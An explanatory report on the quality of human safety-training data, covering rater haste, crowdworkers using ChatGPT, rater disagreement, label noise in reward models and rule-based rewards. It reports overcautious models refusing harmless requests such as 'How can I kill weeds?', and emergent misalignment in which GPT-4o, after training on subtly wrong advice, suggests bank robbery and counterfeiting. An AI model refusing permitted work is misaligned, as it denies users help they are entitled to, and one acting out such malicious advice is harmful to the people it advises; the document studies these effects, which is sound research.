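Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers chose their own pace, and the time they took had almost no correlation with their accuracy. But after the researchers adjusted for workers' backgrounds, attitudes to AI and experimental conditions, slower workers were more accurate. They caught more planted errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. This is weak evidence about the effect of timers, because people who choose to work slowly may differ from those who hurry in ways the researchers did not measure.

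Fast work can also be good. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories, taking a median of 5.2 minutes per pair. The fastest, a professional reader, took a median of 1.8 minutes, and leaving out that person's ratings did not noticeably change the results.

Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and others in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. If this holds for safety ratings, GlobalLogic's managers risked making raters rely more on Gemini by telling them to consult it and finish in five minutes.

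Bonuses for accuracy have mixed effects. Beck and colleagues paid £1.95 for the task and offered half the workers another £0.75 if they finished in the top 10%. The offer, worth less than 8 pence to a worker with an average chance of winning, made no difference. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) reports a proofreading experiment with a base payment of $0.50, in which bonuses improved the work only when they were large enough, and raising them further added little.

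These experiments varied a bonus on top of fixed pay. They did not compare hourly pay with pay per task, so Anthropic's impression that hourly workers wrote better conversations remains untested.

A little extra work also affects judgements. Beck and colleagues required half their workers to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and those workers marked fewer figures as wrong than the others did. A safety project that asks for a written explanation only when a rater marks an answer as unsafe could discourage such ratings in the same way.

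There is less evidence on fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row in the first batch and between 1.7 and 1.9 times in later ones, and agreement fell. Tiredness would explain this, but the trend was clear for only two of the three. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), people who labelled toxic content said it distressed them and reduced the time they were willing to work. Mixing in positive material helped somewhat.

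### Workers who let ChatGPT write

A worker who is short of time can also have a model do the writing. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The researchers estimated that this would take four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. A worker who pasted the abstract into ChatGPT and finished in one minute would earn $60 an hour.

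To estimate how many workers used AI to write their summaries, the researchers trained a classifier on human-written summaries from an earlier study and 320 ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts. It was right about 99% of the time on summaries not used in training. They then ran it on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It put the probability of machine writing above 50% for 21 summaries (46%) and above 98% for 15 (33%). The usual estimate of 33% to 46% comes from these two thresholds, but with so few summaries the real uncertainty is wider, from about 20% to 61%.

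The researchers also logged keystrokes, which the classifier did not use. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Another 13 summaries contained pasted text but shared little wording with the abstract, and the classifier labelled 10 of those as machine-written. These results are good evidence that many workers used a model, though the exact share is much less certain.

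A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested ways to prevent workers from using language models. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they randomly assigned 720 people on Prolific to different instructions and obstacles. With no restrictions, an estimated 28% of summaries were model-written. This fell to 16% when the researchers directly asked people not to use a model and showed them the abstract as an image, which they could not copy as text. Current chatbots can read images, so that obstacle would probably be less effective today.

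Workers' own accounts of whether they used AI are unreliable. In the same experiment, 31 people left strong signs of using a model, such as finishing implausibly fast or pasting in leftovers from ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of Prolific participants say they use language models for open-ended questions. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for people who write safety-training examples.

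Using a model does not always make the work worse. The summaries that the classifier attributed to a model resembled one another more than the human ones did, but they also kept more of the essential keywords (40% against 31%), so they might suit a client who only wants good summaries.

A developer who pays people to write safety examples is usually paying for human judgement about what to refuse. Suppose a worker has to answer a harmless question from a user who wants to know whether a flatmate is reading her messages. The worker asks a chatbot, it refuses, and the worker submits the refusal as her own work. Supervised fine-tuning would then teach the new model to over-refuse as the chatbot did. If a second worker checks the example with the same chatbot, the two workers will agree, and the mistake will look like a well-supported judgement.

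Copied requests may also lack variety, as the template attacks in Anthropic's data did, though the repetition would be less obvious. Because chatbots often refuse to write harmful requests, workers may rely on them more for safe responses and benign counterparts.

### Carelessness, lack of knowledge and honest disagreement

Raters can differ because one was careless, because one lacked some knowledge or because they honestly disagree. More time should help most with carelessness. It helps less with lack of knowledge, since a rater must also be able to find and understand the answer. There is little reason to expect more time to settle an honest disagreement.

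Two of these causes appeared in *Code Red!* (2025), for which researchers labelled 1,000 model responses to harmful programming requests. Labellers sometimes disagreed because one of them had overlooked a short warning in a long answer, which they would probably have noticed if they had read more slowly. In other cases they disagreed about how helpful a harmless answer must be before it stops counting as a refusal.

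Taking a majority vote among raters can remove some careless mistakes. For *BabelSafe* (2026), ten raters, paid $12 an hour, judged each sampled item. On responses written to be borderline, individual ratings matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time and the majority vote 82.7%. A language model produced the labels, so some of the remaining mismatches may be the model's mistakes.

A vendor can also look for careless raters by hiding questions with known answers among the real ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe a simple model of why the choice of question matters. A rater pays attention to a share *a* of the items and picks at random on the rest. If a share *p* of attentive raters would prefer answer A, then

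P(rater picks A) = a × p + (1 − a) × ½

If attentive raters prefer the refusal in a pair 95% of the time, a rater who pays attention to only 60% of items and guesses on the rest picks it 77% of the time. If attentive raters split evenly, the less attentive rater also picks it half the time, so the question can't be used to measure effort. Check questions should therefore have a nearly certain answer, and they should look like ordinary questions so that raters don't treat them differently.

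Checking a random sample against an expert's choices works less well because it also penalises people who honestly disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves instead. The standard can't be very strict, though, because people's judgements can change within days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which tested ordinary preferences rather than safety judgements, ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

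In the emissions experiment, workers caught 82% of the planted spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors they could only catch by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Many workers evidently looked carefully enough to find a wrong digit but didn't know how to apply the rules, so a longer timer alone might not have helped them much.

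*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared ways of checking facts in AI answers. When an AI rater handled the answers it was confident about and people handled the rest, 89.3% of the ratings were correct. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found, but the benefit of the search results disappeared as raters gained practice. Showing people the AI's verdict and its confidence made them rely on the AI too much.

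### What 123 raters disagreed about

Google's DICES dataset is the best-known attempt to record disagreement about safety instead of averaging the ratings. Most projects use three to five raters per item, but Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic backgrounds to rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" meant that rater had rated the conversation unsafe.

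Some of the material is very mild. *SimBench* (2025) reprints one example, from a companion set of 990 conversations, in which the chatbot tells someone that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to.

The median time per conversation was 120 seconds, or seven and a half seconds per safety question, before allowing for time to read the conversation. Aroyo and colleagues recorded how often each rater took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median. They removed 19 raters for poor work, including some who were suspiciously fast and some who gave every conversation the same label.

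Other safety projects also treat speed as a warning sign. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, flagged raters who finished in under 20 minutes, though the researchers checked these raters' comments and consistency before discarding their work. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) advised raters that an item typically needs two to five minutes. These rules are sensible, but neither project tested whether a different time would produce better ratings.

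The 104 DICES raters who remained after the removals still disagreed a great deal. About 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Agreement also varied between ethnic groups, which random clicking would not readily explain. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) likewise found that raters' backgrounds affected their safety ratings. But when the researchers repeated that study after four months, raters were not always consistent between the two rounds, so background explains only part of the disagreement.

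Raters' personal experience may also matter. According to *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic, while those who had witnessed such content had 0.78 times the odds. If a comment would otherwise have a 50% chance of being rated toxic, those odds correspond to chances of 60% and 44%. The researchers suggest that witnesses may become desensitised. If the same happens at work, people who label abuse for months could become more lenient, but the study did not follow anyone over time.

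Google's trust and safety experts also rated the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of the raters on 34% of them. On 30% of all the conversations, the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe. With 104 raters per conversation, random mistakes should largely cancel out. But hurried raters may click "no" to every question, and those mistakes would all push the result towards "safe", which is the direction of most of the disagreements. The experts also know the policy better because they write the rating guidelines, and some raters may find the policy too strict.

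Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that sincere disagreement is hard to separate from rater error and poor task design. Varying raters' time limits would help. If raters with twice the time agreed more closely with the experts, haste probably explained part of the gap.

Ordinary raters can agree closely with experts. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that, in a project on hate speech on German TikTok, an expert agreed with the majority of crowd workers on 88% of items, and on 96% of items where the workers were unanimous.

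### When experts disagree

Expertise and preparation do not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers about mental health, after a 90-minute session in which they practised with the scales and discussed their differences. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales, and the researchers treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed slightly more about answers on suicide than about those on attention deficit disorder.

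The raters agreed least on whether the chatbot was clear about its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5, and explained afterwards that an answer deserved a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both views are reasonable, and neither seems to result from rushing.

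Three people are a small sample, and anyone can produce a coherent explanation for their ratings afterwards. The measure also counts a difference in strictness between raters as disagreement. That difference would not matter in a preference comparison, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer. So the low figures probably overstate the problem for reward models, though a rater who gives almost every answer the same mark may not have a clear preference either.

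Other clinicians disagree about similar material. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm" in 27.5% of 229 disagreements, making this the most common kind. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated concerning chatbot behaviour, and two people's ratings of the same item had a correlation of only 0.41.

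A developer could settle the psychiatrists' dispute about limits by deciding whether a chatbot must always say that it is not a professional. The psychiatrists could then probably rate most answers alike in a few seconds. Giving them an extra half hour per answer instead would be unlikely to bring them much closer to agreement.

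## Experiments on how few or faulty examples change a model

A few hundred safety examples can change how a model behaves, because its earlier training on much of the web already included refusals and warnings as well as instructions for burglary. Safety training mostly teaches the model which of these to produce. In a dataset this small, one worker's habits can affect a noticeable share of the examples.

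### From 2,000 examples to ten

In the best-known early experiment, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions written by Anthropic's red-team workers, turned them into instructions, had GPT-3.5 write safe answers and reviewed the results. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and trained three small models by supervised fine-tuning.

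Without safety examples, one of the models, LLaMA 7B, gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples made its answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000, only 2% to 5% of the training data, made them substantially less harmful. Scores on general tests barely changed. With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model was needlessly cautious about more than half of 50 harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as "How can I kill weeds?"

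Models trained on the red team's original questions obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests rewritten as instructions. If a worker writes every request as a question ("How do I...?"), the model may therefore still obey harmful requests phrased as instructions, even after training on more of those questions.

The figure of 2,000 is not a general threshold, because results depend on the training data and the model. The safety examples in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* contained no harmless requests. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) used preference comparisons instead. In that study, Llama-3.1-70B began to refuse many more harmless requests after 2,000 examples and refused over 20% of them at nearly 4,000, while the other models stayed fairly stable.

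In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before answering. They trained it separately on ten examples from each of three safety datasets. Its average safety score rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%, but the share of harmless requests in XSTest that it answered fell from 100% to between 30% and 52%. The ten examples from one dataset all happened to be harmful requests, and the model trained on them answered 44% of the harmless requests in XSTest. When trained on that dataset's full 959 examples, which also taught it to recognise when a request was not harmful, it answered 81%.

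Ten examples are enough to teach a model to refuse, but apparently not enough to teach it when to refuse. Learning when to refuse depends much more on what the examples contain.

### Choosing and wording the examples

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,400 examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless ones that look harmful. They chose the harmful requests to cover as many kinds of risk as possible in few words. For the harmless half, one model rewrote each request until a safety filter flagged it but a second model classified it as harmless. The table compares Qwen3.5-9B's average results on several tests after training on this set and on larger ones.

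| Training data | Number of examples | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' set | 2,400 | 90.3% | 84.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 89.9% | 71.5% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 97.3% | 59.7% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 94.9% | 64.6% |

The small set did better than WildJailbreak, which is about 100 times larger and also includes harmless requests. It produced a less safe model than TRIDENT-Edge, which has only harmful requests, so a developer that cares mainly about preventing harm might still choose TRIDENT-Edge. The clearest evidence about quantity is in the last two rows, where randomly discarding seven eighths of TRIDENT-Edge lowered safety by only 2.4 percentage points and reduced over-refusal.

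The wording of an answer can matter as much as the choice of request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) had a model edit the answers in 256 examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. A typical answer began with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gave a reason. After training on answers in this form, Llama-3.1-8B fully answered only 39% of XSTest's harmless requests, and refused, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. When the researchers removed the stock phrase and kept the reason, the figure rose to 71%. It was 80% when the reasons named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, and 66% when they used vague wording like "this kind of behavior".

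Kim and Kim's explanation is that the stock phrase is the same in every example, so the model learns to associate it with superficial features of the requests, such as the words "blow up". A specific reason ties the answer to what the person wants to do. The improvement had a small drawback, as the model went from obeying 2% of plainly harmful requests to obeying 4% or 5%.

This experiment resembles the conditions of paid work. A stock refusal takes seconds to paste, while a specific reason takes a minute or two to write. A worker with a short task timer therefore has an incentive to use the stock phrase, and a reviewer could hardly mark it wrong. But a model made the edits, so the experiment measures the effect of the wording, not of time pressure.

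Training on stock answers can also damage abilities unrelated to safety. When Xie and colleagues trained their model on 1,000 short, fixed refusals, its average accuracy on science, mathematics and general knowledge fell from 58% to 19%. When the model first rephrased the examples in its own words, accuracy fell only to 49%, and the model was nearly as safe.

Adding lower-quality examples sometimes still improves a model. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes safety training in Hausa, which has far less material than English. Adding a noisier second tier of examples to supervised fine-tuning cut needless refusals from 40.5% to 24.5%. The same tier barely helped in training on preference comparisons, because its pairs contained two safe answers of different quality instead of a safe and an unsafe one. An imperfect answer from a tired worker may therefore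 be better than no answer, at least where examples are scarce.

### How random mistakes shrink a score gap

For preference comparisons, it is possible to calculate what careless clicks do. Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and random slips reverse a share e of the labels. A then wins in the data either because a rater preferred it and made no slip, or because a rater preferred B and a slip reversed the choice:

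observed preference for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, A appears to win 74% of the time instead of 90%.

The reward model then turns this percentage into a difference in scores. Turning round the formula given at the start, also known as the Bradley-Terry rule, gives the gap:

score gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a preference of 0.9 the gap is 2.20, and for 0.74 it is 1.05. The slips have cut it by more than half.

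| True preference for A | Preference in the data, 20% of labels reversed | True score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The better answer still gets the higher score in every row, and would for any e below one half. But the score gap shrinks most where the preference is strongest. Even if every careful rater agreed, the learned gap could not exceed 1.39. Suppose raters prefer a good answer to a clumsy one 90% of the time, and prefer it to one with bomb-making instructions 99% of the time. The dangerous answer should score 2.40 points below the clumsy one, but with the slips it scores only 0.30 below. RLHF would then push the model away from the dangerous answer only slightly harder than from the clumsy one.

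An error rate of 20% is plausible. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) notes that the rate in preference datasets may be even higher. Raters who guess on 40% of the items, like the inattentive one described earlier, would reverse 20% of the labels.

More data helps against this kind of error. If 20% of labels are reversed, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many (1 / 0.6²) to be equally sure which answer in a close pair raters prefer. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise reversed about a third of 300,000 labels, and the reward model still improved roughly as predicted with more comparisons. Extra labels make the 74% estimate more precise but do not bring it back to 90%. To recover the original gap, a developer also has to estimate the error rate and correct for it.

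### Reward models trained on reversed labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this on HH-RLHF, the dataset that contains the Anthropic workers' choices. Wu randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels and trained two reward models of different sizes. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap for the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it for the larger. The calculation above gives 19% for a pair with a true preference of 0.9, which is reasonably close given that the dataset already contained errors.

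The usual quality check would miss much of this. Developers commonly test a reward model by counting how often it scores the preferred answer higher. Reversing 10% of labels lowered that accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points because, as the table shows, the gap between the two answers' scores can shrink a great deal without changing sign. A vendor whose workers became somewhat more careless might therefore deliver data that passed the client's test.

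Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the labels on the clearest pairs left most of the reward model's signal intact, while reversing them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. The second result is more like the effect of a workforce that consistently prefers the wrong answer on hard choices than the effect of tired raters. Tired raters probably do make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but a rater who guesses on a close pair is right half the time, whereas Wu reversed every one of them.

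Careless labelling seems to harm a reward model's judgement less on clear safety questions than on other questions. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the training labels with arbitrary ones, the reward model still chose correctly on 88% of the safety questions in a standard test, compared with 64% of the hardest chat questions. Raters can quickly see that a recipe for poison is worse than a refusal, so the labels that weren't replaced nearly all agree.

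Asking raters to explain their choices may not catch the slips. Wu also had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had preferred it. In 91% of 200 swaps, they did not report anything wrong. One person who had just rejected an answer that called Lucifer a planet went on to praise its accuracy. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a rater considered the choice carefully.

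### Errors that raters share

Random slips pull every preference towards 50%. A shared error pulls it in one direction, and can push it past 50%.

In a hypothetical comparison, raters choose between a clumsy answer with the right dose of a medicine and a fluent answer with the wrong one. Raters who have time to look up the dose choose the correct answer 60% of the time, a score gap of 0.41 in its favour. Raters who don't have time judge by style and choose it only 45% of the time, a gap of 0.20 in favour of the wrong dose. A developer who buys a million more labels made under the same time limit will measure this false preference very precisely but won't correct it. Longer time limits or a different instruction might correct it.

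The evasive answers that Anthropic's models learned from their raters were an error of this kind. A preference for answers that give an American suicide hotline to users in other countries is another.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that distress could also cause shared errors. If a share f of labels comes from people working under strain, and the strain shifts their preference by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. With a fifth of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%, a score gap of 0.12. RLHF can magnify a small gap like this. In the idealised case, it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(gap / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, this gap more than triples those odds.

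Workers at the same vendor also share instructions, supervisors and schedules, so their judgements may not be independent. For groups of n workers whose judgements have a correlation of ρ within each group, a standard formula gives

effective number of raters = actual number / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If a developer hired 1,000 raters through five vendors, 200 from each, and the correlation between raters at the same vendor was 0.1, the data would be only as informative as data from 48 independent raters. The developer would get much less variety of judgement than the headcount suggests.

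Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that their numbers are illustrations. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters or shown that distress changes their choices. The paper's prediction that strained raters favour answers offering immediate emotional validation is plausible but untested.

The evidence for other shared leanings is much better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies in which raters favoured answers that agreed with the user's beliefs, and RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers. Correcting for length made the reward model fail more than twice as often on requests that needed a long answer.

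Methods designed for random mistakes can also fail when many annotators make the same mistake. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels in HH-RLHF, either at random or in a way that favoured short answers. When 20% or more of the labels were reversed to favour short answers, a method that explicitly models noise did worse than ordinary training with no correction. Another method did better, but a developer has to know what kind of error to expect in order to choose between them.

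### Bad advice that spreads

In the experiments described so far, the damage stayed close to the faulty examples. Models trained on needless refusals learned to refuse needlessly, and those trained on a preference for short answers learned to be brief. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that the damage can spread much further. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to programming requests, all containing security flaws they did not mention. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

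*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, extended the result to ordinary advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write questions on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training on incorrect answers in any one subject made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, it suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are also harder for a reviewer to catch.

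Reinforcement learning had the same effect when an automatic grader rewarded wrong answers. Consistently rewarding a model for its own bad examples can therefore cause the effect without any written by someone else.

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's internal activity. They found a pattern that was strongest on text by morally dubious characters and that increased after training on bad advice. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. They interpret this to mean that the model has learned many characters from its training text, and that playing a malicious one is an easy way to produce consistently bad advice but also brings in that character's other behaviour.

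### What share of bad examples it takes

Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad answers, keeping the total at 6,000. For health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, and for code when 75% were insecure. The internal pattern had already grown with 5% bad answers, when the model still passed every test of its behaviour. They warn against treating anything below 25% as safe, since people who deliberately plant bad data can alter a model with much less.

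Later work found that the number and choice of bad examples matter as well as their share. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the advice, about 300 examples, had roughly the same effect, while 1% was too little. The rate of misaligned answers ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which 5% they picked. These small sets contained only bad advice, so the result does not mean that 5% of bad examples would corrupt an otherwise good dataset.

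*Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, then tested it with an instruction that set up a programming task. Under that instruction, misaligned answers became more common as the share of insecure code rose. A developer who tested only ordinary conversations might miss this, so the thresholds of 25% and 75% may be too optimistic.

However, low rates of misalignment should be compared with the rates that follow training on harmless data. *Position* (2026) reports that after training on harmless statements of aesthetic or scatological taste, a grader classed 5.9% and 4.5% of answers, respectively, as misaligned. A rate of 5% after training on workers' data would therefore be weak evidence about the workers.

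The damage was also easy to reverse in OpenAI's experiment. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues advise developers to take the most care in checking data used near the end of training, which is useful advice for those with a limited budget for careful, well-paid work.

### Deliberately bad data and careless work

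The experiments do not support the conclusion that a vendor's rushed workers could turn a chatbot malicious, because researchers deliberately used a model to write answers that were consistently bad. Careless people make mixed mistakes, such as overstating a dose in one answer, understating it in the next, and getting the third right.

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on naturally flawed human work: insecure code from real projects, wrong answers to mathematics problems and a broader set of faulty questions and answers. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but these models had also become incoherent. Among the models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on flawed data did only slightly and inconsistently worse than those trained on good human data, and the internal pattern linked to malicious characters was not very active.

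This is the closest available evidence on careless work, and it is fairly reassuring, but it has limits. None of the data consisted of safety examples, and the researchers do not rule out a real effect from human data that is more clearly malicious. The starting model also mattered. A version of GPT-4o without safety training already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and training on human data, including good data, as much as tripled that rate.

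Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, note that models wrote every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. They found that training models on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause it, but training them on questions and answers that a model had written from the same pages did. The two sets differed in format as well as authorship, and safety workers write questions and answers, so the web-page result is only weak evidence that faulty examples written by these workers would not cause misalignment.

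The apparent intention behind a faulty example seems to matter a good deal. Paulo and colleagues note that in the original experiment, insecure code did not make the model misaligned if the requests said it was for educational purposes, even though the code was just as flawed. An example does not show why a worker got a dose wrong, and a careless answer may match a malicious one word for word, so the model can only learn from the pattern across many examples.

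Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had an AI system read datasets and predict whether training on them would cause failures such as deception or flattery. The most useful signal was how coherent and deliberate the bad behaviour looked, as opposed to scattered noise. A simple formula using this and three other signals was right about 70% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. This gives some support to the idea that scattered errors are less dangerous, but the researchers did not directly compare careless with deliberate work.

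Careless work can be consistent if everyone takes the same shortcut. For safety examples, the most likely shortcut is a stock refusal, which would make a model unhelpful rather than malicious. Wrong medical advice is more worrying, because in OpenAI's experiment a model turned malicious when only a quarter of its training answers were subtly wrong. Nobody has published data on how often hurried workers write such answers.

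A developer could test the effect of time limits directly by randomly assigning workers to two groups, one with five minutes for each safe response and the other with twenty. Both groups would answer the same 500 requests, and the developer would train a copy of one model on each set of responses. Five hundred examples were enough to change a model's behaviour in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. The developer could compare how often the two models helped with harmful requests, refused harmless ones and gave wrong advice. At $20 an hour, the workers' pay would be only about $4,200. Repeating the test with new groups of workers would cost more, but it would show whether any difference came from the time limit or from the particular people.

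## Replacing human safety examples with written rules and AI feedback

A developer that is unhappy with its workers' safety examples can give the workers more time, write clearer instructions or have a model do the judging, which is known as AI feedback. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed AI feedback methods that need far fewer human judgements.

### The American hotline

OpenAI asked annotators to rank possible answers to requests about self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, according to *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). A model trained on their rankings could learn to give that number to everyone, including people in Nairobi or Dublin, for whom it would be useless.

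Mu and colleagues argue that when instructions are unclear, annotators fill the gaps with their own views, and the model may become too cautious or lecture its users. To correct this, a developer often has to relabel the data or buy more, and even good data goes out of date when the safety policy changes.

The researchers ran into the same problem when they collected human data to compare with their own method. They used annotators who had spent several months on similar work. For each request, the annotators got four answers from a model, scored them from 1 to 7 and wrote an ideal answer. The first model trained on this data refused every harmless request in the test. The instructions asked for varied answers but did not say how often the four answers to a harmless request should include a refusal. Only a third of the harmless requests had one, so the reward model's training data contained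 three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These comparisons made up only 1% of that data. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a refusal from a list of about 50 to the answers for every harmless request. The annotators had followed their instructions, so more care on their part would not have prevented the mistake.

### How rule-based rewards work

OpenAI's alternative starts with a written policy that assigns each request one of three kinds of response. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used when someone asks about ways to hurt themselves, also acknowledges their distress. The model should comply with harmless requests.

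The researchers then break the description of a good answer into propositions, short statements that are either true or false, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response criticises the user's values". They found that models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they rate a whole answer against a long policy. Another language model, the grader, reads the request and the answer and replies only "yes" or "no" to each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" is the proposition's score. The researchers used 18 to 23 scores for each kind of response, including some that combined several propositions.

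Each number has a weight, and the weighted sum is added to the ordinary reward model's score:

total score = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ...

Here φ is the probability the grader assigns to a proposition, and w is the proposition's weight. The ordinary reward model was trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, so it may well give the highest score to an answer that explains how to break into a flatmate's phone. The table uses invented numbers to show how the rules could correct this, with weights of −3.5 for harmful content, −1.5 for judgemental language and +1 for a brief refusal.

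| Answer | Reward model's score | Harmful content | Judgemental | Brief refusal | Score from rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to unlock the phone | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Refuses and scolds the user | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Refuses briefly and politely | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 requests. For a request it should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one harmful answer. A program then adjusts the weights so that, as far as possible, the better answer in each pair scores at least one point more than the worse one. It does this by minimising the average of

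max(0, 1 + total score of worse answer − total score of better answer)

This takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to raise the total score. The ideal answers also serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

The method still needs some human labels. The researchers themselves judged which propositions were true of each of 518 answers, and used these judgements to improve the wording of the grader's questions. The largest grader agreed with the researchers 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%, so the method depends on a capable model.

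### Safer or less cautious

The researchers compared three large models. The first learned only from helpfulness data, the second also learned from the annotators' repaired safety data, and the third learned from the rules. Members of the team rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The researchers also used the grader's propositions to automatically score answers to a different set of requests.

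| Training | Unsafe answers, human ratings | Harmless requests refused, human ratings | Unsafe answers, automatic | Harmless requests refused, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| Human safety data | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.0% | 15.6% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.1% |

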